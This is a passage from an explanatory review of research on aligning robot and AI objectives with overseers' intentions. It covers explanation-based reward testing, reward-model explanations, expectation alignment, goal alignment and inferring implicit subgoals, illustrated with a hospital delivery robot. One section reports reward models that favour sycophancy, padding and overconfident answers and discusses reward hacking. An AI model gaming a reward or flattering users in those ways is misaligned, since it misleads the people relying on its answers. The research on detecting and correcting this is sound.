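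The system worked out this edit to the objective from a disagreement, and the user can judge it as a finding. Kraske and colleagues mainly intend it to remind users of the program's objectives. They note that the same process could also update the program's weights, but leave that out of their work.

The delivery robot shows how rough the estimate is. Suppose the robot knows its overseer would have taken the loop, and the charge is the only weight it can adjust. Given its own costs of 7 and 14, a charge of 7 is just enough to make the loop as good as the ward route, so it estimates 7. The overseer has a charge of 8 in mind, so the estimate is close. But the robot would also estimate 7 if the overseer had a charge of 50 in mind, or had no charge in mind and wrongly thought the ward was crowded. The method attributes every disagreement to the objective, which is the error Gong and Zhang found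 in programs that learn from people's ratings.

Kraske and colleagues acknowledge that many sets of weights can explain one action, and that their estimate is poor when the user's weights are far from the program's. An overseer would most want to know about these large differences. They present a single example as a proof of concept, without a user study, and suggest that several rounds of explanation and feedback could improve the estimate.

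### Testing a learned reward

When an agent has learned its reward from data, there may be no written objective to check. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) proposes a framework, REVEALE, for testing and repairing such a reward. The agent learns from pairs of trajectories (records of the states an agent passed through), with each pair labelled to show which trajectory is better.

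One example is a self-driving car whose training data always show the driver stopping for a person who is crossing with dogs. At least four rewards fit these data. The car might have learned to stop for pedestrians, for pedestrians with dogs, for pedestrians or dogs, or for any object, including a plastic bag. The designers want it to stop for pedestrians or dogs. If it has learned to stop only for pedestrians with dogs, it will behave well until it meets a pedestrian or a dog alone.

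REVEALE works in a loop:

1. The agent calculates how probable each possible reward function is, given the rankings, and selects the most probable one.
2. A tester picks a state from the training data and asks the agent to explain its reward there. The agent gives the reward and a score for how much each feature of the state contributed to it.
3. The tester approves or rejects the explanation. After a rejection, they either supply the correct scores or choose between this explanation and one from another plausible reward function.
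4. The agent rules out reward functions that conflict with the feedback, and the loop starts again. It ends when the selected reward passes every test.

*Verification and Validation of AI Systems Using Explanations* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2024) gives an example of an explanation that should fail. For a car approaching a person with dogs, the scores are 0.25 for the pedestrian, 0.15 for the dogs, 0.5 for the two together and 0.1 for other objects. The low score for the dogs suggests that the car may not stop for a dog alone, even though the tester asked only about a situation from the training data.

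The same approach would solve the delivery robot's masking problem. A tester who asks about a corridor with sleeping patients would see a score of zero for the patients, however the robot scores the lift and whichever route is currently best. This would work only if the patients were on the list of features.

Mahmud and colleagues prove four propositions, the last three of them for rewards that are weighted sums of features:

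- If the agent treats the rankings as fully reliable, only reward functions that fit every ranking and pass every test keep any probability.
- A single correct explanation from the tester removes all ambiguity if it uses gradients, which measure how much the reward changes with each feature. For a weighted sum, the gradients are the weights themselves.
- If the tester only ranks pairs of explanations, each ranking is expected to halve the set of possible rewards. Removing x% of them takes log₂(1/(1 − x/100)) rankings, or about seven for 99%.
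- A correct saliency map can leave up to 2^d possible rewards, where d is the number of features. A saliency map shows the size of each gradient but not its sign, so every feature could be good or bad. With five features, that leaves up to 32 possibilities.

The single-explanation result is less impressive than it sounds, because a tester who can write down the correct gradients already knows the reward the agent is trying to learn. Ranking explanations is more realistic, but the halving result assumes the explanations are random, and Mahmud and colleagues note that this may not hold in practice.

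They tested REVEALE in five small simulated domains where the training data left out something important or contained misleading coincidences. In LavaLand, for example, the training data contained no lava. The table shows the average reward in new situations after ranked feedback, where higher is better. LIME, the third type of explanation, fits a simple model to the reward in nearby states. The baseline is ordinary reward learning from the same kind of rankings, and the last column shows what an agent achieves with the true reward.

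| Domain | Baseline | Gradients | LIME | Saliency maps | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WaterWorld | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| DogWalk | −4.19 | −2.01 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| LavaLand | −7.72 | −2.50 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Road navigation | −6.20 | −4.41 | −5.07 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| CoinRush | 0.00 | 29.11 | 29.34 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

Gradient explanations matched the true reward in two domains and came very close in two others. The exception was road navigation, where roads with good mobile reception also tended to have bad accident records. More training data of the same kind would not have produced the gains seen in the other domains. The baseline's accuracy stopped improving after 128 trajectories for the simpler rewards and 1,024 for the more complex ones, because the extra data contained nothing about the new situations.

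The type of explanation matters a great deal. Mahmud and colleagues conclude that any of the explanations improves on the baseline, based on how well the learned rewards rank new trajectories. But in DogWalk, the agent trained with saliency maps earned far less than the baseline. The maps correctly identified dogs as important but didn't show whether the reward for them should be positive or negative. An overseer who approves such an explanation because it highlights the right feature could be approving a reward with the wrong sign.

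The testers in these experiments appear to have been simulated. The paper describes the tester as a person, but it reports no participants and averages its results over 60 random seeds. According to the 2024 paper, the tester can be either a person or an automated function. A simulated tester can consult the true reward and does not tire, whereas a person would have had to rank 64 pairs of explanations for the simpler rewards and 256 for the more complex ones. REVEALE also treats feedback as correct, so one mistaken ranking could rule out the right reward. Mahmud and colleagues leave to future work guarantees that allow for an inaccurate tester.

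### What a reward responds to and what it ignores

People often find a pair of behaviours easier to judge than a list of scores. In *Explaining Learned Reward Functions with Counterfactual Trajectories*, Wehner, Oliehoek and Cavalcante Siebert (2024) show the user part of what the agent did, an alternative from the same starting point, and the average reward for each. For example, a car that drives straight gets 4 and one that swerves towards the other lane gets 2, which suggests that the reward function penalises swerving.

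Many alternatives would tell the user little, so Wehner and colleagues choose among them using a weighted sum of six criteria. The two rewards should differ clearly, and the two behaviours should be similar and short. The alternative should also be something the agent might plausibly do, begin at a moment when the choice of action matters, and add something to the examples the user has already seen. Their best algorithm adapts Monte Carlo tree search to explore possible alternatives step by step, and it took about 15 seconds per explanation.

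To measure how informative the explanations were, Wehner and colleagues trained a neural network on 800 of them as a stand-in for a person. The reward function came from a simulated burning building where an agent rescues people and fights the fire. The network's predictions of the rewards for new behaviours had a correlation of at most 0.60 with the real rewards, so it had learned something general about the reward function but missed a good deal. The researchers point out that they tested one reward function in one environment, and that a person might learn quite differently than a network given 46 ready-made features.

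The most useful criterion for the network was a large difference between the two rewards. This could be a drawback for an overseer looking for a missing consideration. To discover that the delivery robot's reward has no penalty for passing close to patients' beds, they would want to compare a trip near the beds with an equally long trip along the far wall. The two trips' equal rewards would reveal the fault, but a method that looks for large differences would tend to pass over the pair.

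Jiang, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Language Reward Models via Contrastive Explanations*, use both kinds of comparison. They study reward models, which are programs that learn from people's choices between answers and then score a language model's answers during its training. They take two answers and have another language model make the one the reward model scores higher worse, or the other one better, in a particular respect. The new answer is a counterfactual if the change reverses the ranking, and a semifactual if the change is not enough to reverse it.

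In Jiang and colleagues' example, a student asks for advice about a school exam. Making the preferred answer vaguer lowers its score, but it still scores higher than the other answer. Making it encourage cheating drops its score below the other answer's. If the answer that encouraged cheating had still scored higher, that semifactual would have been a warning that the reward model gave honesty too little weight. By repeating this over many pairs of answers, they estimate how sensitive a reward model is to each of 15 attributes, including correctness, harmlessness and verbosity. The overseer has to choose these attributes in advance, so the method may miss a preference that nobody thought of.

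### Explaining reward models in words

Reward models still need this kind of scrutiny. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models and found persistent problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. They also found new biases, including some related to the styles of particular language models and the order of answers.

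*RewardExplainer* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to compare two answers and describe what the reward model seems to have rewarded, in its own words rather than from a fixed list of attributes. It then tests each description by adding the behaviour to the lower-scoring answer, which should raise its score, and removing it from the higher-scoring answer, which should lower its score. The explainer first learns from examples written by GPT-4o, and then from the results of these tests.

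After this training, between 38% and 48% of its explanations passed both tests, depending on the reward model and the explainer. The pass rate was 35% to 38% for GPT-4o and 19% to 23% for the method of Jiang and colleagues. Even the best explainer failed at least one test more than half the time. Some of these failures may be due to the rewriting, since a language model made the changes and might have altered something else too.

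The explanations were much better at predicting preferences, and those from the explainer with the 48% success rate predicted which answer the reward model preferred 92% of the time. But an explanation can predict a preference without identifying its cause. For example, an explanation that cites friendliness could predict the preferred answer only because the friendlier answer is also longer and the reward model favours length. An overseer should therefore check whether changing the behaviour changes the reward before treating such an explanation as a finding about the objective.

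He and colleagues used their explainer on 50 pairs of answers and identified six ways one reward model might reward appearance over substance: padding, polished language, repeating the user's own details, adding related topics, sounding decisive, and giving precise figures for uncertainty. In one example, the plain answer is that a model's accuracy should be around 70%. The altered answer adds that the result will stay close to this with "roughly 80–90% confidence", which makes it sound more careful.

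Someone still has to decide which of these preferences are faults. A numerical estimate of uncertainty is useful if evidence supports it, and restating the user's details can prevent a misunderstanding. He et al. used another language model, GPT-5.5, to pick out the suspect preferences, so that model did much of the judging that an edit to the objective leaves to the overseer.

They then tried to repair the reward models by adding each suspect behaviour to answers that people had rejected and training the models to keep preferring the better answers. One model's score on a reward-hacking benchmark rose from 70.2 to 78.7. The same amount of ordinary training data raised it to 76.2, so the explanations accounted for only a small part of the improvement. For the other two reward models, ordinary data produced about 60% of the gain.

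*Explainable reinforcement learning from human feedback to improve alignment* (2025) traces a high reward back to the training data. In the simplest case, the reward is a weighted sum of an answer's features. If the reward model scores the better answer higher in each of several training comparisons, it will also give a high score to a new answer whose features are a mixture of the differences within those pairs. The explanation consists of the comparisons closest to the new answer. An overseer who has already found a fault could use them to examine the human choices that may have produced it.

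### Repairing the behaviour or the objective

An overseer who reads an explanation may correct what the agent does without correcting what it is trying to achieve. In *Interactive Explanations*, Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) gave 13 people with no expertise in reinforcement learning a program that plays a clone of *Super Mario Bros.* The program gets stuck in three places. Participants could pause the game and ask why the program did or didn't take an action. The answer included the goal the program was pursuing, such as killing an enemy or making progress. To find this goal, the system simulated the next two seconds and picked the part of the reward that grew the most.

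Participants could then edit the explanation by choosing a different action, goal or set of relevant circumstances. The program trained in similar situations with the new goal as its only reward, and used what it learned whenever those circumstances came up again. Twelve of the 13 participants got the program through the level, and eight made all the changes they wanted. Fixing the three faults took about 25 minutes on average.

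Arzate Cruz and Igarashi later investigated the causes by training eight new versions of the program with adjusted rewards. Six versions fixed two of the three faults, and the other two versions fixed none. No version fixed the third fault, in which the program ran into enemies when there were coins above it. The researchers therefore believe that this fault came from a wrong model of how the game works, and that the other two faults came from a misspecified reward. The participants had repaired both kinds of fault in the same way, without needing to know the cause of each.

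Such a repair is quick, but it leaves the original reward unchanged. For example, the overseer could make the delivery robot take the loop whenever it reaches this ward, which would stop the trips that surprised them. But the reward would still include no penalty for disturbing patients, so the robot could wake people in the next ward it had to cross.

A robot can also point out gaps in its objective before it surprises anyone. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a robot that learns to carry a cup of coffee by watching people do it. The demonstrators always keep the cup upright, but they sometimes pass close to a laptop and sometimes keep away from it. They may not care about the laptop, or they may have been too busy with the cup to think about it.

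Merker and colleagues express this ambiguity by giving each feature two numbers, its weight in the person's reward and the attention the person paid to it. The probability of a demonstration is proportional to

exp(sum over all the features of attention × weight × amount of the feature).

If a person pays no attention to a feature, its weight doesn't affect what they do, so their demonstrations contain no information about that weight. The robot looks for features that vary more than they would if people were attending to them. It then tells the person, for example, that it is uncertain how to handle the distance to the laptop, and asks for new demonstrations with this in mind. In simulation and in a user study with a real robot arm, this recovered people's rewards significantly better than random questions or passive data collection.

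The robot can ask only about features it already has, and a language model helps decide which are relevant. The robot may also mistake a constraint for a preference. If porters always pass the beds at the same distance because the ward is narrow, the robot may infer from their consistency that they prefer that distance, and never ask about the patients.

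## Recovering what the overseer wanted

If the overseer and the robot share a bad objective, comparing their models does not reveal it. An example is the constructed hospital case where the charge of 8 is in force but the ward route still has the lower total, 15 against 16. The differences between the models do give a clue to what the overseer wanted, though. By the overseer's figures, the charge is enough to keep the robot out of the ward, so they may well have wanted it to stay out. Mechergui and Sreedharan build on this kind of reasoning with a robot that works out what the specified objective would have led to in the world as the overseer imagines it, then tries to bring about the same outcome in the real world.

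### Expectations and the rewards that express them

*Expectation Alignment* describes an intended outcome by how often the agent visits certain states. The measure is occupancy frequency, in which later visits count for less because of the discount factor. An expectation consists of a set of states, a relation such as "=" or ">", and a number between 0 and 1. The hospital overseer's expectation set has two members:

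- visits to the ward = 0
- visits to the operating theatres > 0

A reward function is human-sufficient if every policy the overseer thinks the agent might choose under it satisfies the whole expectation set in the overseer's domain. The reward with a penalty of 8 is human-sufficient, because the overseer calculates a total of 12 for the ward route and 10 for the loop, and so expects the robot to take the loop. The same reward is misspecified, because the best policy in the robot's domain goes through the ward. This overseer could fix the problem by raising the penalty above 9, which would keep the robot out of the ward in both domains.

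Mechergui and Sreedharan assume only that numerical limits can express what people want, not that people think in those terms. They say an overseer would write a reward instead of listing their expectations because the list could be much longer than the reward, and because the overseer would leave out anything they thought could not happen, such as the robot jumping onto a table.

### Two swapped switches

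Sometimes no reward that the overseer would accept produces the behaviour they want. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove this with an example in which a robot can press switch A or switch B. One switch leads to a safe state and the other to an unsafe one, and the robot cannot act afterwards. The overseer wants the safe state and believes that A leads there, but B does. Let *a* and *b* be the rewards for pressing A and B.

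1. The overseer accepts a reward function only if *a* > *b*. Otherwise they think the robot might press B and end up in the unsafe state.
2. With *a* > *b*, the robot presses A.
3. Switch A leads to the unsafe state.

Every reward the overseer accepts therefore fails. A reward with *b* > *a* would work, but the overseer would reject it. The robot can reach the safe state, so its abilities are not the problem.

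The proof requires rewards to depend only on which switch the robot presses. If the overseer could instead reward the end state, with 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe, they would expect the robot to press A and it would press B, but the outcome would still be right. Mechergui and Sreedharan define a reward as a number attached to an action in a state, and the robot takes no action in the end states, so their definition excludes such rewards. The proof is valid only because of that definition, though, and their experiments attach rewards to states.

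A different constructed example proves the same theorem without this restriction. An overseer wants a cleaning robot to spend between 40% and 60% of its time in a ward. They believe that its low setting keeps it there 30% of the time and its high setting 50%. The true figures are 50% and 70%. Let *l* and *h* be the rewards for choosing each setting, and *w* the extra reward for being in the ward full time. The overseer expects the high setting only if

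*h* + 0.5*w* > *l* + 0.3*w*, which means *h* − *l* > −0.2*w*.

The robot chooses the low setting, which is the right one, only if

*l* + 0.5*w* > *h* + 0.7*w*, which means *h* − *l* < −0.2*w*.

No numbers satisfy both conditions. The trouble is that the overseer wants a moderate amount of something, whereas a reward for time in the ward always favours either more of it or less. (A reward could express the wish if the robot's state included a running count of its hours in the ward.)

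A simpler solution, which Mechergui and Sreedharan do not pursue here, is for a robot that knows both models to tell the overseer that the switches are the other way round. The overseer would then write a reward for pressing B. This is ordinary model reconciliation followed by a new instruction. It takes more effort from the overseer, who has to learn how the robot's world works and then specify the task again.

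### What the robot asks

The algorithm in *Expectation Alignment* handles two kinds of expectation: states the robot must never visit and states it must visit.

1. Find the highest value that any policy can achieve for the specified reward in the human's model.
2. For each state, look for an optimal policy in that model that visits it. If there is none, the state may be forbidden.
3. For each state, look for an optimal policy in that model that avoids it. If there is none, the state may be a goal.
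4. Switch to the robot's own domain, and look for a policy that avoids everything on the forbidden list and visits everything on the goal list. If one exists, follow it without asking anything.
5. Otherwise, ask the overseer about the states that stand in the way, update the lists and return to step 4.

The lists are certain to include the states the overseer cares about. The overseer would not have accepted the reward if an optimal policy in their model had visited a forbidden state or missed a goal. The lists also include many states the overseer does not care about, so the robot has to ask.

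Mechergui and Sreedharan give two reasons not to treat states with low rewards as forbidden and states with high rewards as goals, though doing so would be easier. People often put hints about how to do a task into the reward, so a high reward may mark only an intermediate step. They may also give no reward for something they regard as certain or impossible.

In the hospital, the only optimal policy in the overseer's model takes the loop. The ward goes on the forbidden list, and the lift and the theatres go on the goal list. The robot can satisfy both lists by taking the loop, so it does this without asking any questions. If the lift breaks down, the robot has to ask whether it must avoid the ward and whether it must use the lift. If the overseer insists on avoiding the ward, the robot reports that there is no acceptable route.

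A linear program, which optimises a sum under a set of linear constraints, chooses the states to ask about. It gives each listed state *s* a number *d*(*s*) that measures how badly the policy fails there, and it minimises the sum of these numbers under three conditions:

- for each possibly forbidden state, visits to *s* − *d*(*s*) = 0
- for each possible goal, visits to *s* + *d*(*s*) ≥ 0
- no *d*(*s*) is negative, and the visits match a policy that the robot can follow

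The robot asks about every state where *d*(*s*) is positive. As printed, however, the goal condition is always satisfiable with *d*(*s*) = 0, even if the robot never leaves the pharmacy, because visits cannot be negative. The condition for goals the overseer has confirmed, visits ≥ 0, has the same flaw. Replacing the zero on the right-hand side with a small positive threshold ε fixes both conditions, because *d*(*s*) must then make up any shortfall at an unconfirmed goal, and the robot must visit a confirmed one. The threshold must be small enough to allow for late arrivals, because with a discount factor of 0.9, a visit after 40 steps counts for about 1.5% of an immediate one. The experiments probably used such a threshold, since a robot that could satisfy every condition by staying where it was would have had nothing to ask.

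Even with this repair, a policy that reaches the theatres one time in a hundred satisfies "visits > 0", so an overseer who wants reliable deliveries needs a threshold above 0.

The linear program also leaves out the reward, so once the robot has its lists, it would take the loop however slow the lift was. If the charge of 8 measures how much the overseer minds disturbing patients, the ward route is the right choice, at 15 against the loop's 16, but this robot takes the loop without asking the overseer.

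The method also assumes that the robot has the reward the overseer meant to give it. Mechergui and Sreedharan set aside errors in communicating the reward, such as bugs in its code, and the missing charge in the main hospital example is an error of this kind. Without the charge in its reward, the robot would calculate that the overseer, who puts the routes at 4 and 10, must have expected it to go through the ward. It would list the ward as a possible goal and the loop as possibly forbidden, and go through the ward without asking. The overseer must first find the missing charge by reconciling the two models. Expectation alignment is useful when both sides have the same reward but that reward still leads to the wrong outcome.

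### How many questions it took

Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on five kinds of grid world, each in four sizes, with five random versions of each size. The robot had to reach a goal and avoid some randomly chosen squares, and the human's model was wrong in some respect. The table shows averages for the smallest and largest grids.

| Grid world | What the human's model gets wrong | Size | Questions | Time | Expectations the baseline violated |
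|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walkway | A moving walkway is missing | 4×4 | 2.2 | 8 s | 1.6 |
| | | 11×11 | 14.3 | 139 s | 3.6 |
| Obstacles | The positions of obstacles | 4×4 | 2.4 | 10 s | 1.4 |
| | | 11×11 | 11.8 | 135 s | 6.0 |
| Four Rooms | Which doors the robot may use | 5×5 | 1.4 | 3 s | 1.4 |
| | | 12×12 | 4.4 | 225 s | 1.0 |
| Puddle | The positions of puddles | 5×5 | 3.0 | 13 s | 1.1 |
| | | 11×11 | 2.4 | 133 s | 1.3 |
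| Maze | Which paths are open | 3×3 | 1.7 | 6 s | 1.0 |
| | | 9×9 | 7.5 | 35 s | 1.4 |

An 11×11 grid has 121 squares, so even 14 questions is a small share of those possible. An older method of choosing questions, minimax-regret querying, solved none of the problems within 30 minutes, because it first had to calculate an exponentially large set of policies.

The baseline in the last column is a modified version of inverse reward design, a method that infers a true reward from the specified one. To save time, Mechergui and Sreedharan left out the inference. They gave every state on the goal list a high reward and every state on the forbidden list a negative one, and had a planner maximise the total. This baseline cannot distinguish a forbidden square from a harmless one or query the overseer. Its violations are therefore good evidence that querying the overseer helps, but weak evidence against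 inverse reward design.

Mechergui and Sreedharan say that their method never violates an expectation. That guarantee depends on the robot knowing the overseer's domain exactly and how the overseer predicts its plans. It also depends on truthful answers, which the researchers supplied in their experiments by looking up the correct ones.

An appendix relaxes the assumption that the overseer predicts only optimal policies. The robot considers every policy that a noisy-rational overseer might expect with more than some minimum probability. A state may be forbidden if at least one of these policies avoids it, and may be a goal if at least one visits it, so the lists of possible forbidden states and possible goals get longer. In the hospital, an overseer who compares 12 with 10 expects the ward route with 12% probability. If the minimum is 10%, the ward and the lift both end up on both lists.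 No policy can satisfy those lists, so the robot has to ask about routes it could otherwise have settled for itself.

### A plan as evidence

A plan described by the overseer gives the robot better evidence of what the overseer wants than a reward does. In *Goal Alignment*, the user wants good tea but asks the household robot only for tea. The user also tells the robot how to make it: fetch the ladder, put it by the cupboard, climb it, take the good leaves and make the tea. The user doesn't know that the robot cannot climb ladders.

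Mechergui and Sreedharan have the robot simulate this plan in the user's model and list the facts that hold at the end: the tea is made, the leaves are good, the ladder is by the cupboard, and the robot has used it. If the plan would have satisfied the user, their true goal must be somewhere in this list. If the robot can make the whole list true in some other way, it can go ahead without asking which facts matter.

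It can't do that here because it can't use the ladder. Asking "Is tea all you want?" would not help much, since the user would never think to mention that tea needs water. But the user can easily answer a question about a single fact, such as whether they would mind tea made without water.

To decide what to ask, the robot looks for facts that would explain why the user's plan is longer than the stated goal requires. The probability that fact *f* belongs to the true goal is proportional to

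exp(−β × |cost of the user's plan − cost of the best plan for the stated goal and *f*|),

with both costs taken from the human's model. The user's plan has five steps. Suppose the shortest way to make any tea at all has two. Adding "made with good leaves" to the goal raises the minimum to five, which matches the plan exactly and gives a score of 1. Adding "made with water" leaves the minimum at two, so with β = 1 the score is about 0.05. "Used the ladder" also scores 1, so the plan alone does not show whether the user cares about the leaves or the ladder.

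The robot combines these scores with an estimate of how much each answer would help settle whether it can achieve the true goal. It stops asking when the user requires something it cannot do, when the user's requirements cannot all be met together, or when it finds a plan that achieves everything the user has not ruled out.

The tea task should take only one question, about the ladder. If the ladder matters to the user, the task is impossible, and if it doesn't, the robot can do the rest. But the program asked an average of 4.2 questions over ten runs, and as many as 8. If there were eight candidate facts, asking about them in random order would have taken 4.5 questions on average. One possible reason is that the program used the scores directly as probabilities. The ladder would then have a probability of 1, and the formula would give every question the same value.

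Mechergui and Sreedharan also prove that goal alignment is at least as hard as ordinary planning, which belongs to a class of very hard problems called PSPACE. They take any planning problem and suppose the user falsely believes that a single action achieves the whole goal, so the user's plan is just that action. The robot may ask about every fact, but it still has to find a real plan, so solving the alignment problem means solving the original planning problem. The difficulty comes entirely from the planning, so the proof doesn't show that finding out what somebody wants is hard.

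The experiments used 25 standard planning problems. One condition was removed at random from each goal, and the human's model was created by deleting preconditions and effects. The table compares the average number of questions the robot asked with the number of facts it could have asked about.

| Domain | Problems with no questions | Questions in the others |
|---|---|---|
| BlocksWorld | 0 of 5 | 6.4 of 7, 2.6 of 3, 5.9 of 7, 3.8 of 4, 7.3 of 8 |
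| Driverlog | 4 of 5 | 14.1 of 23 |
| Elevators | 3 of 5 | 14.0 of 25, 6.7 of 24 |
| Logistics | 2 of 5 | 10.8 of 12, 9.8 of 12, 10.3 of 12 |
| Rover | 4 of 5 | 29.3 of 55 |

In 13 of the 25 problems, the robot could achieve everything the user expected, so it asked no questions. In the other 12, it asked about 63% of the possible questions. Most of the benefit therefore came from simulating the user's plan, which requires no input from the user. The rule for choosing questions helped much less, and few people would put up with 29 questions about a single task.

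The approach would suit the hospital robot well. If the overseer describes a delivery by the loop, and the robot keeps track of whether it has disturbed anyone, the list of expected facts will include "no patient disturbed". The robot can make the facts on that list true by taking the loop. This works even when the robot's objective lacks the penalty for disturbing patients, because the evidence comes from the overseer's plan rather than the reward.

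### Subgoals nobody mentions

People may state only a goal, without a plan, because they believe that everything else they want will happen on the way to it. In *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues give the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know about the metro and assumes that any route crosses the river and passes through the city centre, both of which they would like to see. Some of the roads are closed, so the system sends them by metro, and they miss both sights.

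Tulli and colleagues call a state a bottleneck if every path from the start to the goal passes through it. In the tourist's model, the river crossing and the city centre are bottlenecks, so mentioning them seems unnecessary. The method treats every bottleneck in the human's model as a possible subgoal.

The robot doesn't need to know the human's exact model. It starts with a set of possible models, finds the bottlenecks in each and combines them. This is feasible even with infinitely many models, because a bottleneck depends only on which results an action can have, not their probabilities. If there are finitely many states and actions, there are only finitely many cases to consider. To test a state, the robot assigns a small hypothetical reward to reaching the goal and a larger penalty to passing through the state. If the best policy still has a positive value, some route to the goal avoids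 the state, so it is not a bottleneck.

Next, the robot works out which combinations of candidates it can achieve. It goes on asking until it reaches one of two results:

- The subgoals that the person has confirmed cannot all be achieved, so no acceptable policy exists.
- It can achieve every candidate that the person has not ruled out, so it need not find out which of them matter.

Suppose the bridge is closed but a metro line stops in the city centre. The robot asks only whether the tourist wants to cross the river. If they do, there is no acceptable route. If they don't, the robot sends them through the centre without asking whether they care about it. Tulli and colleagues prove that an optimal strategy, meaning one that asks the fewest questions on average, can start with the candidates the robot cannot reach at all. The 2025 preprint calculates this average by treating "yes" and "no"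 as equally likely answers.

The robot needs a fairly short list of plausible human models to keep the number of questions down. Every state is a bottleneck in some possible model, so a robot that knew nothing about the tourist's beliefs would have to treat every place in the city as a candidate.

The method would not help the hospital overseer. They know there are two routes, so neither the ward nor the loop is a bottleneck in their model. They care about a place the robot should avoid, and the method identifies only places the robot should visit.

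### Savings in grid worlds and answers from people

In simulations with 20 possible human models, the robot asked fewer questions than one that asked about every bottleneck. It averaged 2.6 questions against the other robot's 3.9 in mazes with 16 squares, 3.8 against 6.8 with 36, and 3.2 against 11.6 with 64. But in the largest version of the Four Rooms world, both robots averaged 3.2. Each average comes from only three runs, and preparing the questions for a grid of 64 squares took more than five minutes.

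The 2026 version of the paper adds a study with 54 people. Some imagined visiting a museum and wanting to pass the port on the way, and the others imagined ordering coffee made with dark roast beans. They saw one robot that asked about everything (22 questions for the museum and 5 for the coffee) and another that asked one question. Overall, 68.5% said they would rather buy the second robot. The preference was statistically significant for the museum (20 of 28) but not for the coffee (17 of 26).

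The participants' answers are more informative than their preferences. All three methods assume that people answer correctly, but these participants gave the answer that fitted the best plan only 68.1% of the time and made four mistakes each on average. Almost everyone was wrong about loading the coffee beans, and 86% were wrong about one of the stations. Tulli and colleagues think the errors confirm that people's assumptions differ from what is best for the robot. They may be right, but the errors also undermine the guarantee, because a wrong "no" lets the robot skip something the person wanted and a wrong "yes" can make it report that an achievable task is impossible. However, the researchers had told participants what to want, and people may make fewer mistakes when the wishes are their own.

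### Choosing between the three methods

| | Expectation Alignment | Goal Alignment | Implicit subgoals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence from the overseer | A reward function | An incomplete goal and a plan | A goal |
| Knowledge of the human's model | Exact | Exact | A set of possible models |
| What might matter | States that optimal policies always or never visit | Facts that hold at the end of the plan | States that the overseer thinks are unavoidable |
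| Can it find things to avoid? | Yes | Yes, if the model has facts such as "no patient disturbed" | No |
| Result, given true answers | No forbidden states, and some chance of reaching each goal | A plan for the true goal, if there is one | Every successful trip passes through all the subgoals, if possible |

Goal Alignment makes the best use of an overseer who can describe a plan, and is the only one of the three that could recover a goal that never reached the robot. Its weakness is that it asks many questions when the robot cannot achieve everything on the list. Expectation Alignment suits a task that already has a reward function, because it asks for no new information unless the robot gets stuck. The method for implicit subgoals needs the least knowledge of the overseer's beliefs but finds only one kind of omission.

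In all three, the robot asks only when it cannot give the overseer everything they might have wanted. This limits the number of questions but can make the plan needlessly slow or expensive. For example, the robot might send a tourist through the city centre without ever finding out that they were in a hurry and would have preferred the direct metro line.

### The case for inferring a reward

The main alternatives to these methods try to learn a reward function instead of a set of required outcomes. Inverse reward design, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, treats the specified reward as evidence about the true one. The designer chose the specified reward for the environment they had in mind, so the agent looks for true rewards that would make that choice sensible in that environment. In an assistance game, which Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed in 2016, the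 agent's only objective is to maximise the person's reward, which it has to infer from what the person does.

Mechergui and Sreedharan object that there may be no single true reward to find. The overseer with the swapped switches would accept only rewards that lead to the wrong state, so an agent looking for one reward that works in both domains will not find it. They add that an agent in an assistance game may have a wrong or incomplete estimate of the person's reward. In *Goal Alignment*, they make the related point that what a person does or demonstrates depends on both what they want and their false beliefs about the agent.

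Supporters of these approaches can fairly reply that the switches cause trouble only if the reward is for pressing one. A reward for reaching the safe state works in both domains. More generally, if the overseer has one destination in mind and some places to avoid, a reward at the destination and large enough penalties elsewhere will work in any domain where the robot can do what the overseer wants. The agent also doesn't need a reward that the overseer would approve while mistaken about the switches, since what matters is the result in the real world.

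Their methods can also allow for false beliefs. An agent using inverse reward design could treat the overseer's domain as the environment the designer had in mind. In an assistance game, it could include the overseer's beliefs in its model of how the overseer acts, much as Gong and Zhang's program estimates beliefs and preferences together.

In the hospital example, the reward lets the robot compare how bad its possible mistakes would be. The overseer wrote a charge of 8, but any charge above 6 would have made them expect the loop, so the true charge could be 7 or 50. In the robot's domain, the loop is 16 and the ward route is 7 plus the charge, so the ward is better only if the true charge is below 9. If the true charge is just over 6, taking the loop is about 3 worse than going through the ward. If it is 50, going through the ward is 41 worse than taking the loop. A cautious robot would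 therefore take the loop, but if the lift became much slower, it would have a reason to ask the overseer. The robot in *Expectation Alignment* also takes the loop, but would do so however much worse it was than the ward.

This reply does not cover the cleaning robot, whose overseer wants it in the ward about half the time. No reward based on its settings and location can express that in both domains, but an expectation set can in two lines. Expectation sets are also easier to check with the overseer, who can more easily say whether the robot must stay out of the ward than whether the penalty for entering should be 8 or 12. A robot could use both, treating firm limits as expectations and other preferences as penalties to weigh.

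A robot can also learn about someone's goal without asking. *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (2026) describes a robot that starts with a list of reasonable goals, each considered equally likely. It plans several moves ahead and favours actions that both advance its own task and make the person's next move likely to reveal their goal. After each move, it updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. This avoids interrupting the person, but the robot can recognise only the goals on its list.

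### Asking through a language model

Recent work tests language models on the same problem. *BASIS* (2026) tests whether an AI agent notices the mistaken belief behind a request. In one case, a user sees an error about a missing software module, and the useful response is to switch to the right software environment instead of following the request. *Expectation Alignment of Language Models for Real-World User Expectations* (2026) shares a name with the 2024 method but does not model the user's beliefs about the agent. It measures how many of a user's criteria for a good answer a language model can predict from the first question. It identifies those criteria from the user's later comments.

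Sikes and Sreedharan adapt Goal Alignment more directly in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026). They created 500 planning problems in which the human has false beliefs about the starting state and the robot has lost between one and five of its goals. They gave a language model the human's and the robot's planning models, along with the human's plan, and asked it to name all the human's goals. The main comparison used three fairly small open models: Gemma-4-26B, Qwen3.5-27B and Mistral-Small-24B.

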